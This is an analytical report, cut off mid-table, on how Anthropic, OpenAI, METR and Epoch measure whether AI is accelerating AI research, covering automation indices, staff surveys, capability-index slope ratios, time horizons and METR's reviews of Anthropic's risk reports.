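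Anthropic produced the index by having its own models read internal work records, including Slack messages and other documentation, and rate how far AI had automated the work in those records. It then calculated the share of work at each level. In August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so roughly two thirds was at AL3 itself. None of the measured work was at AL5.

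The difference between AL3 and AL4 depends on how much direction a person gave, and written records may not show that. A researcher who thinks about a problem all afternoon, discusses it with a colleague and then types a two-line prompt leaves much the same record as one who gave it no thought. Claude may also overrate its own contribution. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the trend, but only if Anthropic rated every month in the same way. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

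The share of work that Claude leads can also rise quickly even if models improve steadily. A task counts towards the 26% only once Claude moves from collaborating on it to leading it, and many tasks can cross that line within a few months. Suppose the ability needed to lead a task follows a bell curve across Anthropic's work. If models improved as much over the next six months as they did while the share rose from 1% to 26%, the share would reach about 85%. It would then level off because little work would be left. The index would seem to show an explosion followed by a slowdown, even though the models had improved at the same pace throughout.

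### Why a share of work is not a rate of progress

In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary called the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures a share, not a speed, and converting one to the other requires knowing how much human time each level of automation saves.

I assume that the shares refer to working time before AI, that the 26% of work Claude leads now takes people a tenth of the time it used to, and that another 10% takes as long as before. The remaining 64% is collaborative, and nobody has published how much time Claude saves there. The table shows the results for four guesses at that saving, assuming that labour and compute have equal weight in research, that algorithms and compute contribute equally to progress, and that compute keeps growing as before.

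| Human time that collaborative work takes, compared with before AI | Labour uplift | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 | 1.10 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 3.1 | 1.39 |

The same index figures are compatible with progress that is 10% or nearly 40% faster. Most of that difference comes from the collaborative work. If the work that Claude leads took people no time, the labour uplift in the second row would rise only from 1.74 to 1.82.

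The speed-up since February would also be much smaller than the more than 26-fold growth in the share of work led by Claude. If all the work that Claude led in August was collaborative in February, and collaborative work takes 70% of the time it used to, then the labour uplift rose from 1.37 to 1.74 and the acceleration factor from 1.09 to 1.16, making progress about 7% faster.

The share could rise without any of the old work getting faster. If a lab has 100 research tasks, none of them led by AI, and adds 35 low-effort tasks that AI can lead, then AI leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%. Given how much of Claude's work at Anthropic would not otherwise have happened, some of the real increase probably came from added tasks like these.

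Ryan Greenblatt argues in a post for Redwood Research that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than staff working ten times as fast, partly because people may spend much of their time learning enough about a task to instruct the AI. It is not clear whether that time should count as the staff's work or the AI's.

### Agent hours and task success at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

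OpenAI's most quoted figure is 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, as of mid-August. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than staff worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of agent running time for each eight-hour human day, added up across parallel agents and any agents they start. This does not mean that AI does three days of research for each day a person works, because an agent can do a week's work in an hour or spend an hour on an approach that fails.

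The cost of this use is better evidence that agents are valuable. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI could have sold that computing power or used it for experiments instead. But even if $7,000 a day is worth spending, it isn't clear how much it speeds up the research.

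The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research output than running time, but OpenAI's available compute also grew significantly over the period. Researchers with more compute would have run more experiments without help from agents, and OpenAI has not separated the two effects.

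Some of OpenAI's more convincing evidence comes from its research support channel, where researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in 2026. OpenAI knows of no other human-run support channel that took over these requests. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them to work on other improvements. Agents seem to have removed a source of delay, though OpenAI did not estimate how much time this saved.

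OpenAI also sorted the text its agents produced by type of research work. Every category grew between January and August, with notable growth in technical help and the monitoring of training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. This fits the view that people still do most of the planning, but the amount of text is a poor guide to importance, because a decision to cancel a training run can fit in one sentence.

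The results by task length are more useful for estimating labour uplift. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, which were grouped by how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the 4–8 hour group needed at least one human intervention.

The value of an agent on such a task depends on how often it succeeds and how long the interventions take. Suppose a task would take a researcher six hours by hand, and the researcher redoes it by hand whenever the agent fails:

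| Agent's success rate | Time spent steering the agent | Average human time per task | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 hours | 4.4 hours | 1.4 |
| 60% | 30 minutes | 2.9 hours | 2.1 |
| 80% | 30 minutes | 1.7 hours | 3.5 |

OpenAI published the number of interventions but not their length, so its data cannot distinguish the first row from the second. The classifier also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many of the more exploratory parts of research.

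Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, gave a more sceptical reading, that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. The 80% horizon is the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Average success rates can rise while this horizon stays flat, for example if agents' success rate stays at 80% on one-hour tasks, which keeps the horizon at one hour, but rises from 40% to 60% on six-hour tasks.

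A flat horizon would still differ sharply from the trend on METR's benchmark, where the horizon has doubled about every four months. At that pace, it would have grown 2.8x between January and July. Real tasks may be messier than benchmark tasks. Researchers may also have given agents harder tasks of the same length as the agents improved, in which case the horizon would have stayed flat despite the improvement.

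Totals can also hide declines. After OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its strongest model, on 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models for reinforcement learning fell by 59% within a week. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the loss, so the total barely changed.

OpenAI did not convert these measurements into an acceleration factor. It expects the overall pace of progress to rise less than the individual metrics, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and compute may constrain progress more.

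### Staff estimates of a fourfold gain

Asking researchers about their total output avoids the need to add up separate activities. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4x as much output with Mythos Preview as without any AI models, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The restriction to those projects was meant to exclude work people do only because AI has made it easy, though it may not exclude extra analyses within the same project.

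Anthropic finds the overall claim plausible but thinks the true gain in March was probably somewhat smaller. Developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated their speedup by a factor of about 1.5, and the same error here would reduce the 4x figure to about 2.7x. There is no particular reason to expect the same error, since Anthropic's staff have much better tools than those developers had and far more experience with them.

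Greenblatt's more basic objection is that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x meant. It could refer to faster staff or more staff, or it could just mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. When he wrote, Anthropic had published almost nothing about how it worded the question or how long people spent answering it. He guessed, with low confidence, that AI was as useful as having staff work about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. He also thought well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

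He also calculated how much faster AI progress would be if AI really were as useful as having everyone work four times as fast. He gives labour a weight of 0.55 in algorithmic research and attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms. Algorithmic progress would then be about 2.15 times as fast and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to Anthropic's threshold of 2. Replacing the 4 with his own guess of 1.55 makes overall progress only 1.18 times as fast. He wrote that if he came to believe the 4x figure, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years rather than four.

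Anthropic concluded that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of about 40x, roughly ten times what it observed. Greenblatt thought an uplift of about 5x would be enough. If algorithms account for two thirds of progress, Anthropic's figure implies a weight of about 0.25 for labour and 0.75 for compute. Wiblin also inferred from Anthropic's document on Mythos Preview that the company considers compute much more important than labour. Anthropic's reassurance depends heavily on this weight, and the evidence on how labour and compute combine is too weak to establish what it should be.

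Changes between surveys might be more reliable than any one answer, because a constant bias would cancel out. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd compares the 4x with Anthropic's February survey about Claude Opus 4.6, which had a median of 2x and a mean of 2.5x. Taken literally, these results mean that one new model doubled the staff's estimated output. Greenblatt's estimates rose much less. In *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos Preview announcement, he put the speedup in research engineering at about 1.4x at the start of 2026 and 1.6x a few months later. The bias in the surveys may not have been constant, since people are likely to be most enthusiastic about a model they have just started using.

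A broader survey by METR (2026) also found lower figures than Anthropic's poll. Its respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any subgroup. METR thinks this may be because they had its earlier findings about overestimation in mind. If knowing about this bias changes people's answers, the survey partly measures their opinions about AI rather than its effect on their work.

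### METR's review of Anthropic's February survey

Anthropic has also used a staff survey to decide whether a model was dangerous. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The company's autonomy tests had mostly stopped being useful because models scored too well on them, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

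METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, found that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The most serious problem with the survey was that its lowest-probability answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have chosen it, and the result would have seemed unanimously reassuring.

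Five of the 16 participants initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misunderstood the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Because Anthropic followed up only on high answers, it could not catch underestimates among the other eleven.

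METR also thought that the wording might have led people to give lower estimates. In the survey's introduction, the company told respondents that the survey was one of its main ways of ruling the capability level in or out, and the table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

METR also identified a gap in the argument itself, which a better survey would not have fixed. Showing that AI cannot fully replace researchers does not rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

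METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the original report. It based its agreement largely on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is not available for a model that a company uses only internally. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, though it made no redactions.

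METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%. It also suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs, which might give earlier warning. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, likewise propose tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. This share should rise as AI takes over people's work, but it also rises when a company simply buys more chips.

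*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company disclosures. METR says that reports of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes. Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and let outside evaluators monitor key metrics, which would make it harder for the company to stop reporting a figure that became awkward.

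Companies also have better evidence than they publish. During the review, Anthropic privately gave METR an analysis of how staff used the model, its results on a capability index, and examples of mistakes Opus 4.6 had made. METR found that this material meaningfully strengthened the case that the risk was low, but was not enough to establish low risk without evidence from outside the company.

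## Breaks in the trend of capability scores

Company records mostly describe the inputs to research, but a speedup should also show in its output, the models. Each year's models should improve on the previous year's by more than they used to. Checking this requires a scale that can compare models from different years and a way to decide whether the trend on that scale has steepened.

### How a capability index is built

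No single benchmark can distinguish between models for long. GPT-2 was much better than the first GPT, but both would score zero on a hard modern mathematics test, while today's leading models all score nearly perfectly on the tests that once separated older ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method from educational testing, where examiners can compare students who sat different exams as long as enough other students sat both. The same method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as a chain of overlapping tests connects them.

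The method gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises as capability passes that level. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two equally difficult benchmarks with different slopes. A model has to gain about 13 capability points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and about 35 to do the same on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, that takes less than a year for ARC-AGI and two and a half years for WeirdML.

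A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume a steady trend over time. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch fixes two models at 130 and 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models in the current version.

Giving each model a single capability score is a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one involving images. The mix of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and the weight of each benchmark is partly accidental. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

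### What a point is worth

Measuring acceleration with an index assumes that a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at 155 as at 135. The formula guarantees this in the narrow sense that a ten-point gain multiplies a model's odds of success on ARC-AGI by about eight from any starting score.

Some outside evidence also suggests that equal steps on the index correspond, more or less, to equal multiples of effective compute, as Anthropic's threshold requires. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe. Capability also tracked the logarithm of METR's time horizon fairly closely (R² = 0.85). But the compute needed for one step differed by family, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds at the top of the scale.

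If every point on the index is off by the same factor, the error cancels when an analyst divides one rate of progress by another, but an error that grows along the scale does not cancel. Suppose real progress is steady at 15 points a year, but each real point above a score of 150 adds 1.5 points to the index. Above 150, the index would rise 22.5 points a year, and the analyst would wrongly report a 1.5x acceleration.

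The index also has the least evidence at the top of its scale. Nearly all models fail a benchmark when it is new, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks. Epoch now leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model that scored above 90% on nearly every benchmark could not be placed on the scale.

### Fitting the slope ratio

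The slope ratio is the growth rate of the index after a chosen date divided by its growth rate before it. The usual fit is two straight lines that meet at the break:

score = a + b × t, before the break

score = a + b × break date + c × (t − break date), after the break

slope ratio = c / b

Analysts normally include only models that set a new record, since a cheap small model's score is little evidence of what frontier models can do. They can estimate the date of the break from the data, as Ho and colleagues did and as Epoch did when it found the change of slope in April 2024, or they can choose the date themselves.

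Letting the data choose the breakpoint gives the procedure many chances to find a bend by luck. When Ho and colleagues ran their procedure on simulated data with no acceleration, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

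Anthropic first published a slope ratio in April 2026, in the system card (the safety and testing report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. It had built its own version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), from about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few of those benchmarks connect Anthropic's results to those of other companies' models, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

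Anthropic took the best-scoring configuration of each record-setting Claude model and tried three breaks, at the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3. These are the results for the two latest breaks:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

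The growth rate before the break barely changes. Nearly all the difference comes from the second line, which in the last row is based on just two models released two months apart.

A little algebra shows why the answer moves so much. If the second line runs through the newest model, then

slope ratio = 1 + points above the old trend / (old slope × time since the break)

In its next system card, for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above an old trend of 13.6 points a year. That surplus is a fact about one model, but the ratio spreads it over however long the analyst thinks the faster period has lasted:

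| Assumed length of the faster period | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months (since Opus 4.6) | 3.6 |
| 4.4 months (since Opus 4.5) | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

These ratios show the same pattern as the published ones but don't match them exactly, partly because the scores changed slightly between the two system cards and partly because a best-fitting line need not pass through the last point. With one model above the trend, we can measure how far ahead it is but can tell very little about how fast progress is now.

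Anthropic concluded that its trajectory had bent upwards, but not because AI had doubled the pace of progress. It gave four reasons. The people behind the gains it could identify said in interviews that AI models had not helped significantly. Earlier models helped build Mythos Preview, so a bend leading up to it could not be evidence of how Mythos Preview itself would affect research. Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain staff reported would speed up overall progress less than twofold. And when Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, or different in kind.

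The interviews are the most direct evidence and also the hardest to check, since Anthropic gave the details only to external reviewers. The point about timing is correct but not very reassuring, because if capability scores reflect only the help that went into a model, a company that waits for them will always be judging the previous generation of tools.

### What else could bend the line

Mythos Preview may have scored above the trend simply because its training run was much bigger. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a model roughly five times as large. Under the relationship that Cunningham and colleagues used, 7 points for each tripling of effective compute, a run about 2.5 times larger than the trend would account for the whole surplus. Under the weaker relationship in the Llama data, the run would have to be about 4 times larger.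 Either seems possible for a model that size, so the surplus could have arisen without a change in the pace of research.

A large training run should produce a one-time jump in scores, after which growth returns to its old rate from a higher level. The next few models looked consistent with that. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored only about a point above the old trend. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.8 had not passed Mythos Preview. Both were probably smaller than Mythos Preview, though, so they are weak evidence about what Anthropic could do with another run of that size.

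Tuning to the benchmarks is a less convincing explanation, because earlier Claude models faced the same incentives. Tuning could bend the trend line only if Anthropic did much more of it for Mythos Preview than before. Still, developers train for what they measure, and most of the AECI consists of Anthropic's internal tests. Anthropic calls the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It found the ratio relatively stable when it removed whole families of benchmarks, but this check would not reveal tuning that targeted all the families.

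The ratio is sensitive to release dates. On the figures above, announcing Mythos Preview a month earlier would have raised the ratio since Opus 4.6 from 3.6 to about 7, and announcing it a month later would have lowered it to about 2.4, even though the model would have been equally good. More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. Epoch AI tested for this when it compared trends in April 2026, by filling in the days between records with a straight line. It still found that progress had generally been faster since reasoning models arrived, but it was using several years of data rather than two months.

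The scores are also noisy. Most benchmarks in the AECI were too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has what Anthropic called quite large error bars. On Epoch's public index, the strongest models of summer 2026 have 90% intervals of about ±3 points. An error of that size would put the ratio since Opus 4.6 anywhere from 2.2 to 4.9. The error is also more likely to be upward, because a model joins the trend only if it scores above the previous record.

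Together, the size of the run and the short interval could explain most of the bend in April 2026. AI may also have contributed, but a single model is not enough evidence to establish that it did.

### Epoch's public index

If AI research in general had sped up, the top score across all companies should also have started rising faster, but it didn't clearly do so. According to Epoch AI, the top score among public models has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

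The public data are compatible with steady progress and also with a modest acceleration, but a doubling of the pace across the whole industry looks unlikely. When two lines that meet in October 2025 are fitted to all the record-setting models in Epoch's table from September 2024 to June 2026, their slopes are about 12.5 and 17 points a year, a ratio of 1.35. One straight line fits almost as well. Comparing only selected dates is a less fair test, and it can show a dramatic change. For example, the record rose by 7 points a year between OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 Pro that October, and then by 21 points a year until GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

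Mythos Preview is not among Epoch's record-setters. Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch's scale and estimated its score at about 161. Todd considered this on trend, and thought the estimate was probably a little too high because Anthropic had reportedly fixed the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. An error in an anchor shifts or stretches all the scores together, so it hardly affects the ratio of slopes, but it makes comparisons with other companies' models unreliable. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch's index about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which supports Todd's view that Mythos Preview was on trend.

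On Anthropic's own chart, however, the same model looked like six months of progress in two months. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks (long tasks in which a model acts on its own), and that mathematics counts for more at the top of Epoch's index. A reader of his post pointed out that Naam's chart used the same Anthropic data and just added the other companies' models.

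Anthropic's progress sped up on Epoch's index, which Anthropic did not design, but part of the speed-up came from catching up with rivals. Its best public models improved by 14 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, then by about 23 points a year up to Claude Fable 5, or roughly 1.7 times as fast. Over much the same months, the record for all companies rose at about 17 points a year. Opus 4.5 was about 3 points behind the best public model in November 2025, and Fable 5 held the record by June 2026. A company can catch up by using methods that its rivals have already found, so catching up is weaker evidence of automated research than a new record would be.

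By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also gave these two and four other models real tasks from its own office, and none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

### METR's time horizon

The other widely used trend is METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time instead of index points. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has a model attempt them, and fits a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. If progress on this scale is constant, the horizon has a constant doubling time, which shortens when progress accelerates.

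METR's January 2026 update gave these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Dividing one doubling time by another gives the equivalent of a slope ratio. Progress since 2024 was 2.2 times as fast as over the whole series and 1.5 times as fast as since 2023. In later readings, the recent doubling time is closer to four months, which would lower the 2.2 ratio to about 1.6.

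Whether the trend appears to break also depends on the success rate used. Todd found Claude Opus 4.6 slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate and on or slightly below it at 80%. Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought the 80% horizon had risen steeply until about o3, while developers were scaling up reinforcement learning, and then returned to its earlier pace.

As with the index, equal steps in time horizon may not be equal progress. Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In this analysis, difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

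This strengthens the case that progress sped up before 2026. In METR's January data, the record horizon doubled about every six months as it grew from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, mostly across the easy stretch. It then doubled about every three months across the harder stretch, reaching 214 minutes with GPT-5. Because the horizon grew faster just as growth became more difficult, the doubling times probably understate the change.

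Errors in the human times distort the trend less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling times by as much as 10%. An error that grows with task length could still distort the trend. For instance, if METR gave the longest tasks to its most skilled testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

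### Why the horizon stopped being readable

METR estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. Finding where a model's success rate drops to 50% requires many tasks that the model usually fails, but METR's longest task took about 30 hours, and few others were of similar length.

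Suppose a suite has ten tasks of around 20 hours each, and a new model's success rate falls with task length as gradually as it did for Opus 4.6, from 80% at one hour to 50% at 14 hours. The new model's horizon is about 43 hours if it solves six of the ten tasks and about 100 hours if it solves seven, so one lucky run would look like more than four months of progress.

As a result, the horizon could not show whether Mythos Preview broke the trend. If the old trend had continued for two months after Opus 4.6, the horizon would have been 17 to 20 hours. Todd's conversion from the AECI implied about 40 hours. The estimate of "at least 16 hours" is consistent with both. The 80% horizon would have been a better test, since Todd expected it to be about 6 hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

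METR added new tasks to its set in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for public models, and its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks include far longer and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Many of the new task lengths are estimates, so errors that grow with length now matter more.

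In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam extends his comparison with OpenAI's real research tasks to October 2026. The 80% horizon on those tasks had grown far more slowly since June than either METR's trend or well-known forecasts implied. If he is right, a bend in benchmark scores may exaggerate the change in research itself. However, his evidence is about OpenAI, and he used little or no data from Anthropic, where the bend appeared.

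### Models the public has not seen

Public indexes can only rank models that outsiders can test. A company that improves its models faster, but also keeps them to itself for longer, may show no acceleration in public at all:

public growth rate = internal growth rate × (1 − monthly increase in the delay, in months)

A developer could double its internal pace from 15 to 30 points a year while its public models kept improving by 15 points a year. This would happen if, over the same year, the delay between finishing a model and releasing it grew from two months to eight, or by half a month every month. Even with a constant delay of six months, the doubling would not show in public scores for half a year, and it would then take several more releases to distinguish from noise.

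Something like this seems to have happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR's assessment covered three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models do not fit that reading, and including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

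Adding unreleased models can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Analysts usually date public models by their release. If they date unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest points move left on the chart and the line gets steeper. If scores rise a steady 15 points a year and the usual delay between the end of training and release is three months, a year's progress after the break would appear to take nine months, a slope ratio of 1.33. The comparison is fair only if analysts date every model at the same stage of development.

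## Has Anthropic's doubling threshold been crossed?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). It did not claim to have observed a doubling in its current models. Under the policy, a doubling that Anthropic expects counts as much as one it has measured.

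This leaves open whether progress at Anthropic has doubled, and how much of any increase is due to AI. The best evidence on both questions comes from METR, which published its assessment on 5 November after eleven weeks with the company's internal data.

### Anthropic's findings from February to November

In February 2026, Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a different, lower threshold, which was full automation of entry-level research. According to its policy page, Anthropic was already uneasy about relying on such judgements, so it had promised a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. METR later found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that the trend in its capability scores bent with Claude Mythos Preview, but did not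 think AI had doubled the pace of progress.

In its August Risk Report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). Anthropic lowered its confidence in that assessment because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Zinner adds that Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2" on its leading indicators. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but believed that its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

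METR also read a private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Zinner reports that METR calculated an implied acceleration of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

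A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so Anthropic's public statement was accurate. But it would also have been accurate at 1.2, so readers couldn't tell how close the company was to its threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also far smaller than the error in any method of measuring acceleration, so a range would have been more useful than saying only whether the estimate was above or below 2.

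Anthropic published more specific figures in the autumn than in August. Zvi cites estimates of at least 1.5x from the Claude Opus 5.5 system card and about 1.7x from the Claude Haiku 5.5 card. METR estimated 1.9x in November. These numbers do not show progress speeding up from month to month. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released.

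| Date (2026) | Subject | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Below the earlier, entry-level research threshold |
| August | Models up to 15 July | Acceleration of less than 2 |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 | Speedup of at least 1.5 |
| By early November | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration of 1.7 |
| 2 November | The company | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model does not meet it, but the assessment is uncertain |
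| 10 November | The company | Threshold met, based on expected progress |

### What METR could examine

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, said the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, according to ETV Bharat.

According to METR's summary, which Zvi reproduces, METR received benchmark scores for internal models, historical measures of algorithmic efficiency, and data on training compute in many areas, headcount, spending on AI agents, and code volume. It also received surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them, records attributing specific improvements to specific people, internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. METR interviewed about 15 key staff. The topics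 were broad, but METR and Anthropic had set them in advance and left out particularly sensitive ones.

Anthropic had not released three of the internal models, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that METR also identified an unreleased model from 2022. It adds that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data, and that METR described its pipeline of information as relatively narrow. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, whom it considered the best informed at the company about measuring acceleration. Their help probably made the work much better, but METR saw much of the evidence with help from people who already had views about it.

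METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and its findings did depend on it.

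McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that details of the speedup were commercially sensitive and could also give competitors a roadmap, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument for redacting a training technique, but it's less obvious why it would apply to something like the wording of a staff survey.

METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. Publishing all the evidence might not have resolved the question, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, but NDTV notes that AI companies give it access to models and free use of them.

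### Two estimates that are easy to merge

METR's assessment contains two estimates of acceleration, and press coverage often treats them as one.

| | Slope ratio | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| What is growing | Scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI | Capabilities on well-specified tasks |
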